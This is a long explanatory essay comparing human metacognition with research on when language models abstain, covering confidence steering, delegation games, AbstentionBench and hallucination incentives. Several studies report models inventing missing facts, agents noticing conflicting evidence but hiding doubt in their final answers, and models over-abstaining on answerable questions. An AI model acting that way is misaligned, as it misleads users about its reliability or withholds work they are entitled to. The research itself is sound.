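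The two researchers divide the decision into monitoring and control. In monitoring, the person estimates the probability that their best available answer is right. In control, they compare that probability with their own cutoff, called the response criterion, and give the answer only if the probability reaches it.

Psychologists score the results in two ways. *Quantity* is the share of all questions that a person answers correctly, and *accuracy* is the share of the answers given that are correct. A witness who names three of the five people present at a crime, and nobody else, has a quantity of 60% and an accuracy of 100%. If she adds one person who was not there, her accuracy drops to 75% while her quantity stays the same.

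| | Forced: correct | Error costs 1: accuracy | Error costs 1: quantity | Error costs 10: accuracy | Error costs 10: quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Five options | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

The option to skip made people much more accurate, though they gave fewer answers. They improved by leaving out answers they doubted rather than by finding better ones, since they changed only about 1% of their answers on the second pass.

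Across both formats, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the higher penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. These figures are adjusted because the students who faced the higher penalty happened to know more to begin with. Without the adjustment, the higher penalty seems to have raised accuracy in the recall group without lowering quantity.

Each further gain in accuracy tends to require withholding more correct answers. A well-calibrated person who withholds ten answers held with 10% confidence avoids about nine errors and loses one correct answer, while withholding ten held with 80% confidence avoids about two errors and loses eight correct answers.

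### How far do people depart from the rule?

The rule puts the cutoff at 0.50 when an error costs one shekel and at about 0.91 when it costs ten. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's actual cutoff from which answers the student gave and withheld. The average was 0.61 at the one-shekel penalty and 0.84 at the ten-shekel penalty, and a single cutoff per student accounted for 92% of the decisions. The students were more cautious when the penalty was higher, but they adjusted too little, which left them too cautious at one shekel and slightly too bold at ten.

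The experiment's design may explain some of this gap. Only the students who chose from five options were too cautious, with an average cutoff of 0.71, while those who recalled their answers averaged exactly 0.50. Answering everything first may also have made people more cautious, since in the second experiment those who did so had an average cutoff of 0.75, against 0.56 for those who began with the free version. The boldness may have arisen because nobody had to pay if they finished with a loss, so a risky answer could cost less than the rule assumes.

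Overconfidence can lower a score more than a badly placed cutoff. Someone who feels 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time will answer when c = 3, expecting to gain 0.2 points but losing 0.6 on average. This was a minor problem in the first experiment, because average confidence was only about three percentage points too high in both formats.

The second experiment, with 30 students, included deceptive questions, which bring a wrong answer readily to mind. For example, many people confidently name Mozart or Beethoven instead of Schubert as the composer of the "Unfinished Symphony". When the students had to answer every question, they were right on 12% of the deceptive questions, but their average confidence was 32%. On ordinary questions they were right 28% of the time, with an average confidence of 31%. Their confidence also discriminated much less well between right and wrong answers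 on the deceptive questions. The correlation between confidence and correctness, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.90 for ordinary questions and 0.26 for deceptive ones.

The option to skip therefore helped far less with deceptive questions, raising accuracy only from 12% to 21%, compared with 28% to 75% on ordinary questions. Students lost as much for an error as they earned for a correct answer, so at 21% accuracy they lost more than half a shekel per answer on average. They used similar cutoffs for both kinds of question, which suggests that the failure was in monitoring rather than control. Koriat and Goldsmith also put together a set of non-deceptive questions that were just as hard, with 11% correct when students had to answer. The option to skip raised accuracy on these to 63%, so difficulty doesn't explain the failure either.

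These students showed little reluctance to admit ignorance, leaving about half the questions blank when an error cost one shekel. But survey interviewers often don't invite people to skip questions, as the instructions here did, or penalize errors. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and about a third of them gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. Some respondents may have guessed what such a law would contain and answered on that basis, which is less of a failure than claiming to know a false fact.

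## Do language models abstain because they are uncertain?

A language model that declines to answer a question may be unsure of the answer, or it may be reacting to the question's wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to separate these explanations in four phases. In the first, the models had to answer every question. In the second, they received the same questions with an option to decline, much as the students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study had. In the third, the researchers altered the activity inside one model, and in the fourth, they told the models how confident to be before answering.

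The experiment used 1,000 short factual questions from the public set SimpleQA, and another language model wrote three wrong options for each. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its wrong options include Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The main results cover GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The last three names include the model's size in billions of adjustable numbers. The models had to reply with a single digit instead of reasoning in writing.

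### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

In the first phase, the team took a model's confidence from the probability it gave to the option it chose. These raw probabilities were too extreme, so the team rescaled them. If the network gives option i the score zᵢ, the rescaled probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over all the options. With τ = 1 this is the raw probability, and a larger τ makes the probabilities less extreme. If four options have the scores 8, 4, 0 and 0, for example, the leading one gets 98% at τ = 1 but only 60% at τ = 4.1, the value that suited GPT-4o. The team chose τ for each model on a separate set of 1,000 questions, so that confidence would match accuracy as closely as possible.

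In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option. Every question had a correct answer, but the researchers told the models that some might not have one, that they should choose 5 if no option was clearly correct, and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

| | Right, no opt-out | Right, with opt-out | Wrong, with opt-out | Abstained | Right among answered | Right among withheld (estimate) |
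|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 59% |

The last two columns follow from the others. For example, GPT-4o gave 337 fewer right answers with the opt-out than without it and abstained on 566 questions, so it would have been right on about 60% of those 566. This assumes the opt-out didn't change its results on the questions it still answered. For Gemma and Qwen, the paper's text gives a slightly higher accuracy on answered questions (60.5% and 73.1%) than its own counts imply.

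The team then fitted an equation to see what predicted abstention. For GPT-4o, confidence from the first phase predicted it far better than three alternatives: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and the question's topic and wording. With all of these in the equation, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any other predictor. The team measured confidence before giving the model an opt-out, so confidence can't be a by-product of the decision to abstain. Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three models.

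According to the team, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. That threshold is rough, since the coefficients listed for an equation with confidence as the only predictor put it at 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. The change from abstaining to answering is also gradual. Even if the threshold is 77%, the fitted curve implies that GPT-4o would abstain on about 27% of questions when its confidence was 97%.

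### Why did accuracy rise only to 69.1%?

With the opt-out, GPT-4o avoided 229 errors but lost 337 right answers. If a right answer earns one point, the opt-out raises its score only when an error loses more than about 1.5 points. Koriat and Goldsmith's students had almost the same accuracy as GPT-4o when they had to choose one of five options (63.5%). With the higher penalty, they answered about 48% of the questions and got 91% of those right, whereas GPT-4o answered 43% and got 69% right. The questions and incentives differed, so this isn't a matched comparison, but it shows that an opt-out can help much more than it helped GPT-4o.

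One reason for the small gain is that GPT-4o's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones only moderately well. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 when they describe the calibration, but 0.75 for the 1,000 questions in the experiment. An AUROC of 0.75 should still have allowed a larger gain. Assuming the confidence scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, GPT-4o would have been right about 82% of the time if it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident.

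GPT-4o therefore had more information about its likely errors than its abstentions reflect. Its confidence alone only weakly predicted whether it abstained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no better than using the overall abstention rate) to 1 (perfect prediction). The instructions may explain some of the remaining variation, because a warning about questions without a correct answer could lead a model to abstain when a question looks like a trick. In about 18% of cases, GPT-4o also favoured a different one of the four real options in the second phase than in the first, so it may have replaced some right answers with wrong ones.

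### Changing the signal inside Gemma

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it. To test whether it is a cause, the team steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, whose inner workings are open to researchers. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained, they picked 25 on which it gave its best option a much higher probability than the opt-out, and 25 on which the gap was small. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the steering vector and applied it in both directions on 500 other questions.

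Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. A vector that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to have opposite effects when its sign was reversed. Steering made little difference to how well Gemma chose which questions to answer. Of the answers it gave, 59.2% were right at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme.

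The team then asked how the vector worked. It might have changed Gemma's confidence, or it might have changed the rule that turns a given level of confidence into a decision. A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, by multiplying the effect of the intervention on that variable by the effect of the variable on the outcome. Kumaran and colleagues used two such variables:

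- The *confidence shift* is the change in the probability of the best real option minus the change in the probability of the opt-out.
- The *policy shift* is the change in how likely Gemma is to abstain when the probability of its best real option stays the same.

Each unit of steering strength lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82 in total. The confidence shift accounted for a reduction of 0.55 (67% of the total effect) and the policy shift for 0.22 (26%), while a reduction of 0.32 passed through neither. These three parts add up to more than the total because the scale isn't linear, so the percentages are not shares of a whole. Controlling for question difficulty changed the results little.

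The team concludes that steering acts mainly on confidence. However, Gemma always gave its most probable answer, so it abstained exactly when the opt-out was more probable than every real option. The confidence shift measures the change in the gap between the opt-out and the real options, so it is almost the same thing as the outcome. Any vector that made the opt-out digit, 5, more probable would appear to work through "confidence".

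The vector has the same problem, because the researchers selected its examples partly by how probable the opt-out was. They did this deliberately, reasoning that a vector should come from the setting in which it is applied. As a result, the vector may represent a readiness to decline as well as doubt about the answer. A vector built from confidence in the first phase, when Gemma had no opt-out, would provide a cleaner test. The experiment shows that a signal which distinguishes firm answers from hesitant ones controls abstention, but not that this signal represents the chance of being right.

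### Telling a model how sure to be

In the final phase, the models had to estimate how likely their answer was to be right, without writing the estimate down. If it was above T%, they had to give their answer. Otherwise, they had to choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing adviser. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

GPT-4o abstained more often as T rose. Its remaining answers became more accurate, by about 1.1 percentage points for every 10 points of T. Adding first-phase confidence to an equation that contained only T raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24, and the two had similarly large effects. For a first-phase confidence of C%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

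T = 1.80 × C − 97.6.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining at T = C. GPT-4o was much more cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at T = 46, and when its confidence was 60%, it did so at T = 10. At 80% confidence, DeepSeek abstained half the time at T = 76, Qwen at T = 67 and Gemma at T = 54.

These results are evidence of control, because the models changed their behaviour when instructed and still abstained more on questions they were less sure of. They don't show that a model compares its confidence with T, as the instruction requires. The equation would fit equally well if a model became more cautious when given a larger number and, separately, tended to abstain when no option stood out.

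The result for Gemma also depended on the wording. With GPT-4o's instructions, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80, and on about a third above that. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at T = 100. This choice guaranteed that Gemma would respond to T, but not that its confidence would affect its abstentions. Confidence predicted abstentions with the chosen wording, but it raised the pseudo-R² only from 0.34 to 0.37.

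Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Their finding that confidence guided abstention in every model they analyzed therefore covers only models that abstained readily. Llama may have had a similar internal confidence signal but not used it to decide when to abstain.

### Does a model's stated confidence add anything?

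So far, confidence has meant the probability of the chosen option. This measure doesn't rule out that a model simply opts out whenever no real option has much support, without evaluating its answer. The team therefore also showed each model its own first-phase answer and asked how likely it was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

This verbal confidence predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the probabilities. Yet it helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the probabilities. For GPT-4o in the second phase, adding it raised the pseudo-R² from 0.15 to 0.22. It added very little for DeepSeek when the team set the threshold. The team interprets the pattern as a sign that models also evaluate their answers, but acknowledges that the results don't establish this.

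Verbal confidence predicts abstention, but it is too weakly related to correctness for knowledge of errors to be the main reason. Confidence and abstention might both reflect a learned caution about certain kinds of question. The team controlled for topic and wording, but the summary it used kept only 23% of the variation in the numerical representation of the questions.

Gemma's internal activity at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted neither measure of confidence. Activity just before the answer predicted both, accounting for 39% of the variation in verbal confidence and 58% in the rescaled probabilities. Gemma's confidence therefore arose as it processed the options, not from the question alone. The later activity also predicted abstention in ways that neither confidence measure explained, and the team doesn't yet know why.

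### Two games that avoid self-reports

Ackerman tried to control more closely for how difficult a question looks. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate, whose ability it can judge from a record of 50 earlier questions. The goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. Ackerman had already given the model the same questions without a teammate, so he could check whether it now passed on those it had got wrong.

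The questions tested factual knowledge or scientific reasoning. Ackerman recorded each question's topic, length, share of non-letter characters, and either its answer type or its human-rated difficulty. He also asked some models what percentage of college-educated people would answer it correctly. He then calculated a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables after removing the part of each that the control variables predict.

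With these controls, many models still tended to pass on the questions they had earlier got wrong. But the correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better.

Correctness is a crude stand-in for uncertainty, because a model can guess right. For models that reveal their probabilities, Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the earlier answer,

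H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out. For four options it is 1.39 if all are equally likely, and about 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. This model evidently used its own uncertainty, even though that uncertainty was an imperfect guide to its errors.

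In the experiments by Kumaran's team, the opt-out competed with the answers because the model had to choose one of five digits, one of which was the opt-out. The dolphin's third paddle competed with the other two in the same way. To test whether this competition mattered, Ackerman had some models first decide only whether to answer or delegate, then showed them the question again if they chose to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained, so competition doesn't fully explain it.

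He also tried a game without a teammate, which is closer to the opt-out that Kumaran's team used. A right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and the model could pass. Compared with the Delegate Game, the models' decisions more closely followed their estimates of what other people would know. With an ordinary opt-out, a model may therefore decide by estimating which questions people find hard, instead of using its own uncertainty.

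Even in the Delegate Game, visible signs of difficulty often influenced the decision at least as much as the model's own uncertainty did. Some of these signs misled the models. For example, several passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

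The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell which answer it would give. Ackerman shows the model a question from the earlier test, hides its previous answer, and tells it that the answer was wrong, sometimes even when it was right. A model that can work out its earlier answer should now choose a different one.

Models also change some answers for no apparent reason, so Ackerman measured how often they did so when he told them that their answer had been lost in transmission. If b is this rate and r is the rate after being told that the answer was wrong, the score is

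(r − b) / (1 − b).

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% after the other message would score 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

A model could also change its answer by picking at random, choosing something implausible or adding noise to its decision. Ackerman checked whether the model's new answers beat guessing on questions it had previously got wrong, whether they were usually its second choice from the earlier test, and whether its probabilities had become more spread out. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that none of these strategies could explain on either set of questions. They weren't the strongest performers in the Delegate Game, which suggests that predicting one's own answer and judging how likely it is to be right are separate skills.

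### Is the ability different from that of people?

Ackerman writes that these abilities seem qualitatively different from those of humans, for two reasons. People seem better at sensing which facts they know than which reasoning problems they can solve, but the models were no better with facts. Also, a person who knows what they answered before would change it when told it was wrong, whereas the models changed their answers too rarely, and mainly when they had been unsure.

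Both claims about people rest on introspection. Ackerman tested no human participants and lists such a comparison as future work. Introspection is weak evidence here, as shown by the people who denied that the position of a pair of stockings could have influenced their choice. People who are sure of a hidden answer might also stick with it because they don't believe it was wrong. Ackerman's results show that the models' self-knowledge is limited, but the difference from people remains a hypothesis.

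### Abstention without an inability to answer

If models abstained only when they couldn't answer, removing the option to abstain should leave them guessing. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logic problems. Models received premises and had to classify a conclusion as true or false. Half the conclusions were true.

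DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite were tested with and without "Unknown" as an answer option. Adding the option cut their average accuracy from about 79% to 60%, and they chose it for 34.5% of the problems. GPT-5.4-nano chose it for 69% of the problems in one of the two sets. When asked again without the option, the models solved about 66% of the problems on which they had abstained, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

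The models chose unrelated words such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular" almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention, whatever its label, and that models may have learned to imitate the outward form of abstaining. But one model wrote that it couldn't determine the truth from the premises and would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The random words show that a model will use any spare option to express doubt, but the doubt may still be real.

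The 66% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model that knew the answers to a third of these problems and guessed the rest would get about 67% right. When "Unknown" was an option, the models were right on about 91% of the problems they answered, so they were abstaining on problems that were harder for them. They also abstained more often when a proof needed more steps. At 66% accuracy, abstaining is even the better choice if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses more than about two.

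Both sets of problems also normally include "Unknown" as a correct answer, for conclusions that the premises neither prove nor rule out. A model that picks it may be making a mistake in logic rather than withholding an answer. This would explain why the models, when asked for their reasons for abstaining, cited the problem rather than their own limitations in at least 94.6% of cases. Those explanations were false, because all these problems had a definite answer, but they match what "Unknown" means in this kind of exercise.

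Other results do support the idea that abstention is a learned habit. A separate program extracted the conclusion from each model's written reasoning. In about 41% of the abstentions, the model answered "Unknown" even though that conclusion was correct. Small versions of Gemma 4 trained to follow instructions also abstained more than small versions without that training, though the difference largely disappeared in bigger versions.

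The extra option made little difference on four-option questions, the format Kumaran's team used. GPT-5.4-nano got about half the questions in one difficult set wrong, yet chose "Unknown" for only 5.6% of them. So the presence of a fifth option probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. The advice to be safe rather than sorry may well have contributed, although the two studies used different models and questions.

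### A shared signal for declining

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as when someone asks for help with a crime. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) searched two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, for internal signals behind abstention on ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests.

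For each kind, the team wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the part that gives a reason to abstain. One pair asked "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. The team computed the difference in average activations between 64 questions that a model should decline and their answerable partners, and called it the *abstention direction*. They then used this direction to steer the model on new questions.

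In some middle layers of Qwen3-4B, subtracting the direction for one kind of abstention reduced that kind of abstention. Adding a direction made the model decline more ambiguous and unanswerable questions, but it couldn't increase refusals of harmful requests because the model already refused them all. Adding a direction also made the model decline questions it should have answered. Random vectors had no such effect.

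The directions also affected each other's kinds of abstention, and they point partly the same way. Qwen3-4B therefore seems to have some general signal for declining, whether it lacks knowledge or is refusing a harmful request. If Gemma has a similar signal, the vector that Kumaran's team built to steer it may have included some of that signal, in which case the drop from 66.5% to 7.0% would partly reflect a change in willingness to answer. Itai and colleagues didn't study Gemma, so this is only a possibility.

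Their own experiment can't show whether models monitor their errors, because the directions come from differences between questions. A model could learn to decline questions about invented-looking names without estimating its chance of answering correctly.

### What remains of the claim that models have no metacognition?

Several language models have something inside them that tracks uncertainty or likely error, contrary to the part of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc's claim that says none do. GPT-4o's probabilities predicted which questions it would get wrong and which ones it would later decline. The Delegate Game shows that some models act on their uncertainty even after controls for how hard a question looks.

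The case for control is good but less secure than the case for monitoring. The steering experiment is the only direct intervention on a supposed confidence signal, and it can't distinguish doubt from a readiness to decline. The results from instructed thresholds and from the version of the Delegate Game in which models decided before answering support control without relying on the steering vector. Each result has its own alternative explanation, but no single alternative explains them all. Someone defending the original claim could still argue that real metacognition requires a separate evaluation of one's own answer, and the evidence from verbal confidence is too weak to rule that out.

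These experiments do little to refute the claim that the sentence "I'm not sure" is simply more text. The decisions that tracked uncertainty were mostly choices of a digit or a teammate. When models had to put their confidence into words, their statements barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The results also don't show whether a model is aware of being unsure, and because none of the four studies tested people, they can't show whether it monitors itself as people do.

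## Do models withhold answers when they should, and do people do better?

Most of the questions in those experiments had a correct answer, so the main good reason to decline was not knowing it. Everyday questions give a careful respondent at least five reasons to hold back:

- **Missing knowledge.** The answer exists, but the respondent doesn't know it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.
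- **Missing information.** A vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give her, but doesn't say what she weighs.
- **A false premise.** Nobody can correctly explain why Marie Curie refused her second Nobel Prize, because she accepted it.
- **Conflicting evidence.** Two reference books give different years for the opening of a bridge, and nothing indicates which is right.
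- **No settled answer.** Nobody knows whether there is life on other planets, and no fact settles whether Rome is more beautiful than Paris.

Some questions call for more than "I don't know." The owner needs to hear that the dose depends on the dog's weight, and the person asking about Curie needs a correction.

### How often do models abstain when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions. It covers six situations that call for abstention: unknown answers, false premises, matters of opinion, missing context, unclear intentions and events too recent for the model's training text. It omits conflicting evidence and tests missing knowledge mainly through questions about recent events. For three of the datasets, the researchers took maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question,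 so a word problem might consist only of "How many eggs does she have left?"

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. The team defined abstention broadly, so a reply that gave a partial answer or stated caveats could count. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model led on every dataset. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. These scores date from 2025, and developers have released more models since.

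The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. If it makes mistakes at random, and equally often in both directions, a true recall of r appears as

0.88r + 0.12(1 − r) = 0.12 + 0.76r.

Such mistakes would shrink the differences between models by about a quarter, so they can't explain the large gaps. Mistakes that depend on a model's style of writing would be more serious. The sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which writes a long chain of thought before answering.

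### Does training to reason make models worse at abstaining?

Kirichenko's team compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions that models should decline to answer, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in maths and science. They often made up the missing facts and then solved the problem using them. When s1.1 could reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Varying the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

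The Tülu 3 models give a hint about the cause, because their developers released a version after each stage of training. Training on example replies and on preferences between replies generally improved abstention, except when context was missing. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers teaches a model to give one even when it shouldn't. If so, the cause may be a lack of unanswerable problems in the training rather than reasoning itself, but these comparisons can't separate the two.

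The reasoning models also expressed more uncertainty in their chains of thought than in their final answers. When the judge read the chains as well, precision fell, meaning that a smaller share of the apparent abstentions were appropriate. The models may have detected some unanswerable questions and answered them anyway, but some of the uncertainty evidently concerned questions that did have answers.

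A prompt describing the situations that call for abstention improved recall without significantly reducing precision. The team argues that the prompt doesn't cure an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But it didn't identify which questions were unanswerable, so the models must have been able to detect some of the gaps they had previously ignored.

### Are people better judges of what they don't know?

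AbstentionBench has no human baseline. The nearest comparisons with people measure judgments of likelihood and confidence instead.

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) split each of 105 items from COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, into two short inferences, such as from "A drought occurred in the region" to "The crops perished." Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each one 30 times with the same guide to the scale.

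People and models largely agreed about conclusions that were very likely or very unlikely. For the rest, people often chose values near the middle of the scale, but the models rarely did. When a new group of people rated 30 of the inferences, their typical ratings closely matched those of the first group across the whole scale, so the middle ratings weren't just noise.

The models' ratings also varied less than people's. This is weaker evidence of a difference, because 30 runs of one model don't differ in experience as 30 people do. The inferences have no correct ratings either, so a model that gives 85 where people give 55 could be overconfident or could have more information about droughts.

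In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 Americans, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard to predict the winners of American football games during the 2023–24 season. After making a week's predictions, but before the games, each estimated how many would turn out right. These estimates could then be checked against the results.

| | Predictions that were right | Estimated share right | Average gap, in percentage points |
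|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 |

The last column shows the size of each gap, whether it was an overestimate or an underestimate. ChatGPT's gap was significantly smaller than people's, but a gap that small doesn't require much self-knowledge. If each pick has a 66% chance of being right, luck alone moves the result of a 14-game week about 10 percentage points from the average. ChatGPT could therefore have done this well by giving a similar, sensible estimate every week, and its estimates did vary little.

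*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an earlier poster on the project, reports that confidence only weakly separated right picks from wrong ones. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, with no detectable difference between people and models.

People predicting football have little chance to use what Cash and colleagues call mnemonic cues, such as noticing that an answer was hard to recall. The team argues that chatbots almost certainly lack these cues because they have no such experiences. Its later studies used a drawing game and factual questions. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, only people adjusted their estimates after doing a task. This is an advantage for people, since revising an estimate requires some information about how the task went. But a chatbot that doesn't revise its estimate may still have such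 information. GPT-4o's answer probabilities predicted its errors much better than its verbal confidence did, so a model can have a useful signal that doesn't appear in what it writes.

People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. Xu, Wen and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B depended less on difficulty than people's does. The models' confidence also changed in stereotyped ways when the researchers told them to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. People playing these roles might do the same, so the comparison needs human participants given the same instructions.

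None of these studies gave people and models the same unanswerable questions with the same way to decline, so they can't show which group abstains better. People don't always abstain when they should, as the Cincinnati survey about a non-existent law showed. A matched test would have to give both groups the same invitation to decline, because its wording affects both.

### Is expressing doubt the same as withholding an answer?

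Someone who says "It's probably Schubert" expresses doubt but still gives an answer. Such a hedge is useful if the listener can tell how much doubt it conveys. A model that uses "probably" differently from people could still be informative if it used the word consistently.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They took a sentence from a model's reply, had the model answer the same question several more times, and counted how many of the new replies contradicted the sentence. If 3 out of 10 did, the model's confidence was 0.7. This measures how consistently a model keeps to a claim, which may still be false. They then averaged the confidence of all sentences containing a particular hedge to find the confidence that goes with that hedge.

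For GPT-5, averages from one dataset were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset, but by 0.26 on questions from another. A user who had learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject could therefore be badly misled on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error across datasets was only 0.12, but its confidence was much the same whichever hedge it used, so a small error was easy to achieve and the choice of hedge was uninformative.

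Models ranked their expressions fairly consistently from one dataset to another, but partly because sentences without a hedge counted as a category. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Whether a model hedges may therefore be more informative than which hedge it chooses. Liu and Cohan did not test people, who may also use "probably" differently depending on the subject.

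In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by language models. He distinguishes hedges that limit a claim, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from "performed" hesitancy, which sounds uncertain without limiting anything. Models used about 0.11 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, while both human groups used about 0.06. Models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 8% for non-experts and 3% for experts.

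The comparison is uneven because only the models were instructed to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced their performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have increased it. He also used a language model to label the markers and didn't formally check its labels against human ones. The results show that model essays can contain many expressions of doubt, but not that models hedge more than people given the same instructions.

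A model may notice a problem during a long task and never mention it to the user. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied this in agents, which are language models that can search the web, run programs and take many steps before answering. In some tasks, the agents received two contradictory passages. In others, they received questions that the underlying model confidently answered wrong from memory, so that they might find contrary evidence as they searched.

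GPT-5, acting as judge, read the steps before the final reply to see whether the agent had noticed a conflict, and the final reply to see whether it admitted uncertainty. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did very well at noticing conflicts in a set of difficult web searches, with an F1 score of 0.90. Yet when its final answer was wrong, it often admitted no doubt. On MoNaCo, another set of research questions, Claude Code admitted uncertainty in 13.9% of its wrong answers and an agent running GPT-5 did so in 1.6%.

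Agents generally admitted doubt less often where they were more accurate. This may be partly because an accurate agent resolves the conflicts it notices, so its remaining errors are the ones it had least reason to doubt. The study covers only five combinations of model and software, but it adds recent evidence for the gap seen in AbstentionBench between expressing doubt while working and expressing it in the answer.

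### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues trace confident false answers (hallucinations) to two stages of a model's development. Kalai and two of his three co-authors work at OpenAI. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

The first stage is the initial training on text. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true and come from the training text, while the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. We can use a language model to sort them by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If this method sorts a share m of the list wrongly, then the share of errors in the text the model generates is at least

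2m − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after this training. For birthdays, V/E is also small, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If m is 10%, the model will therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time. In short, a model that can't recognize errors will also generate them.

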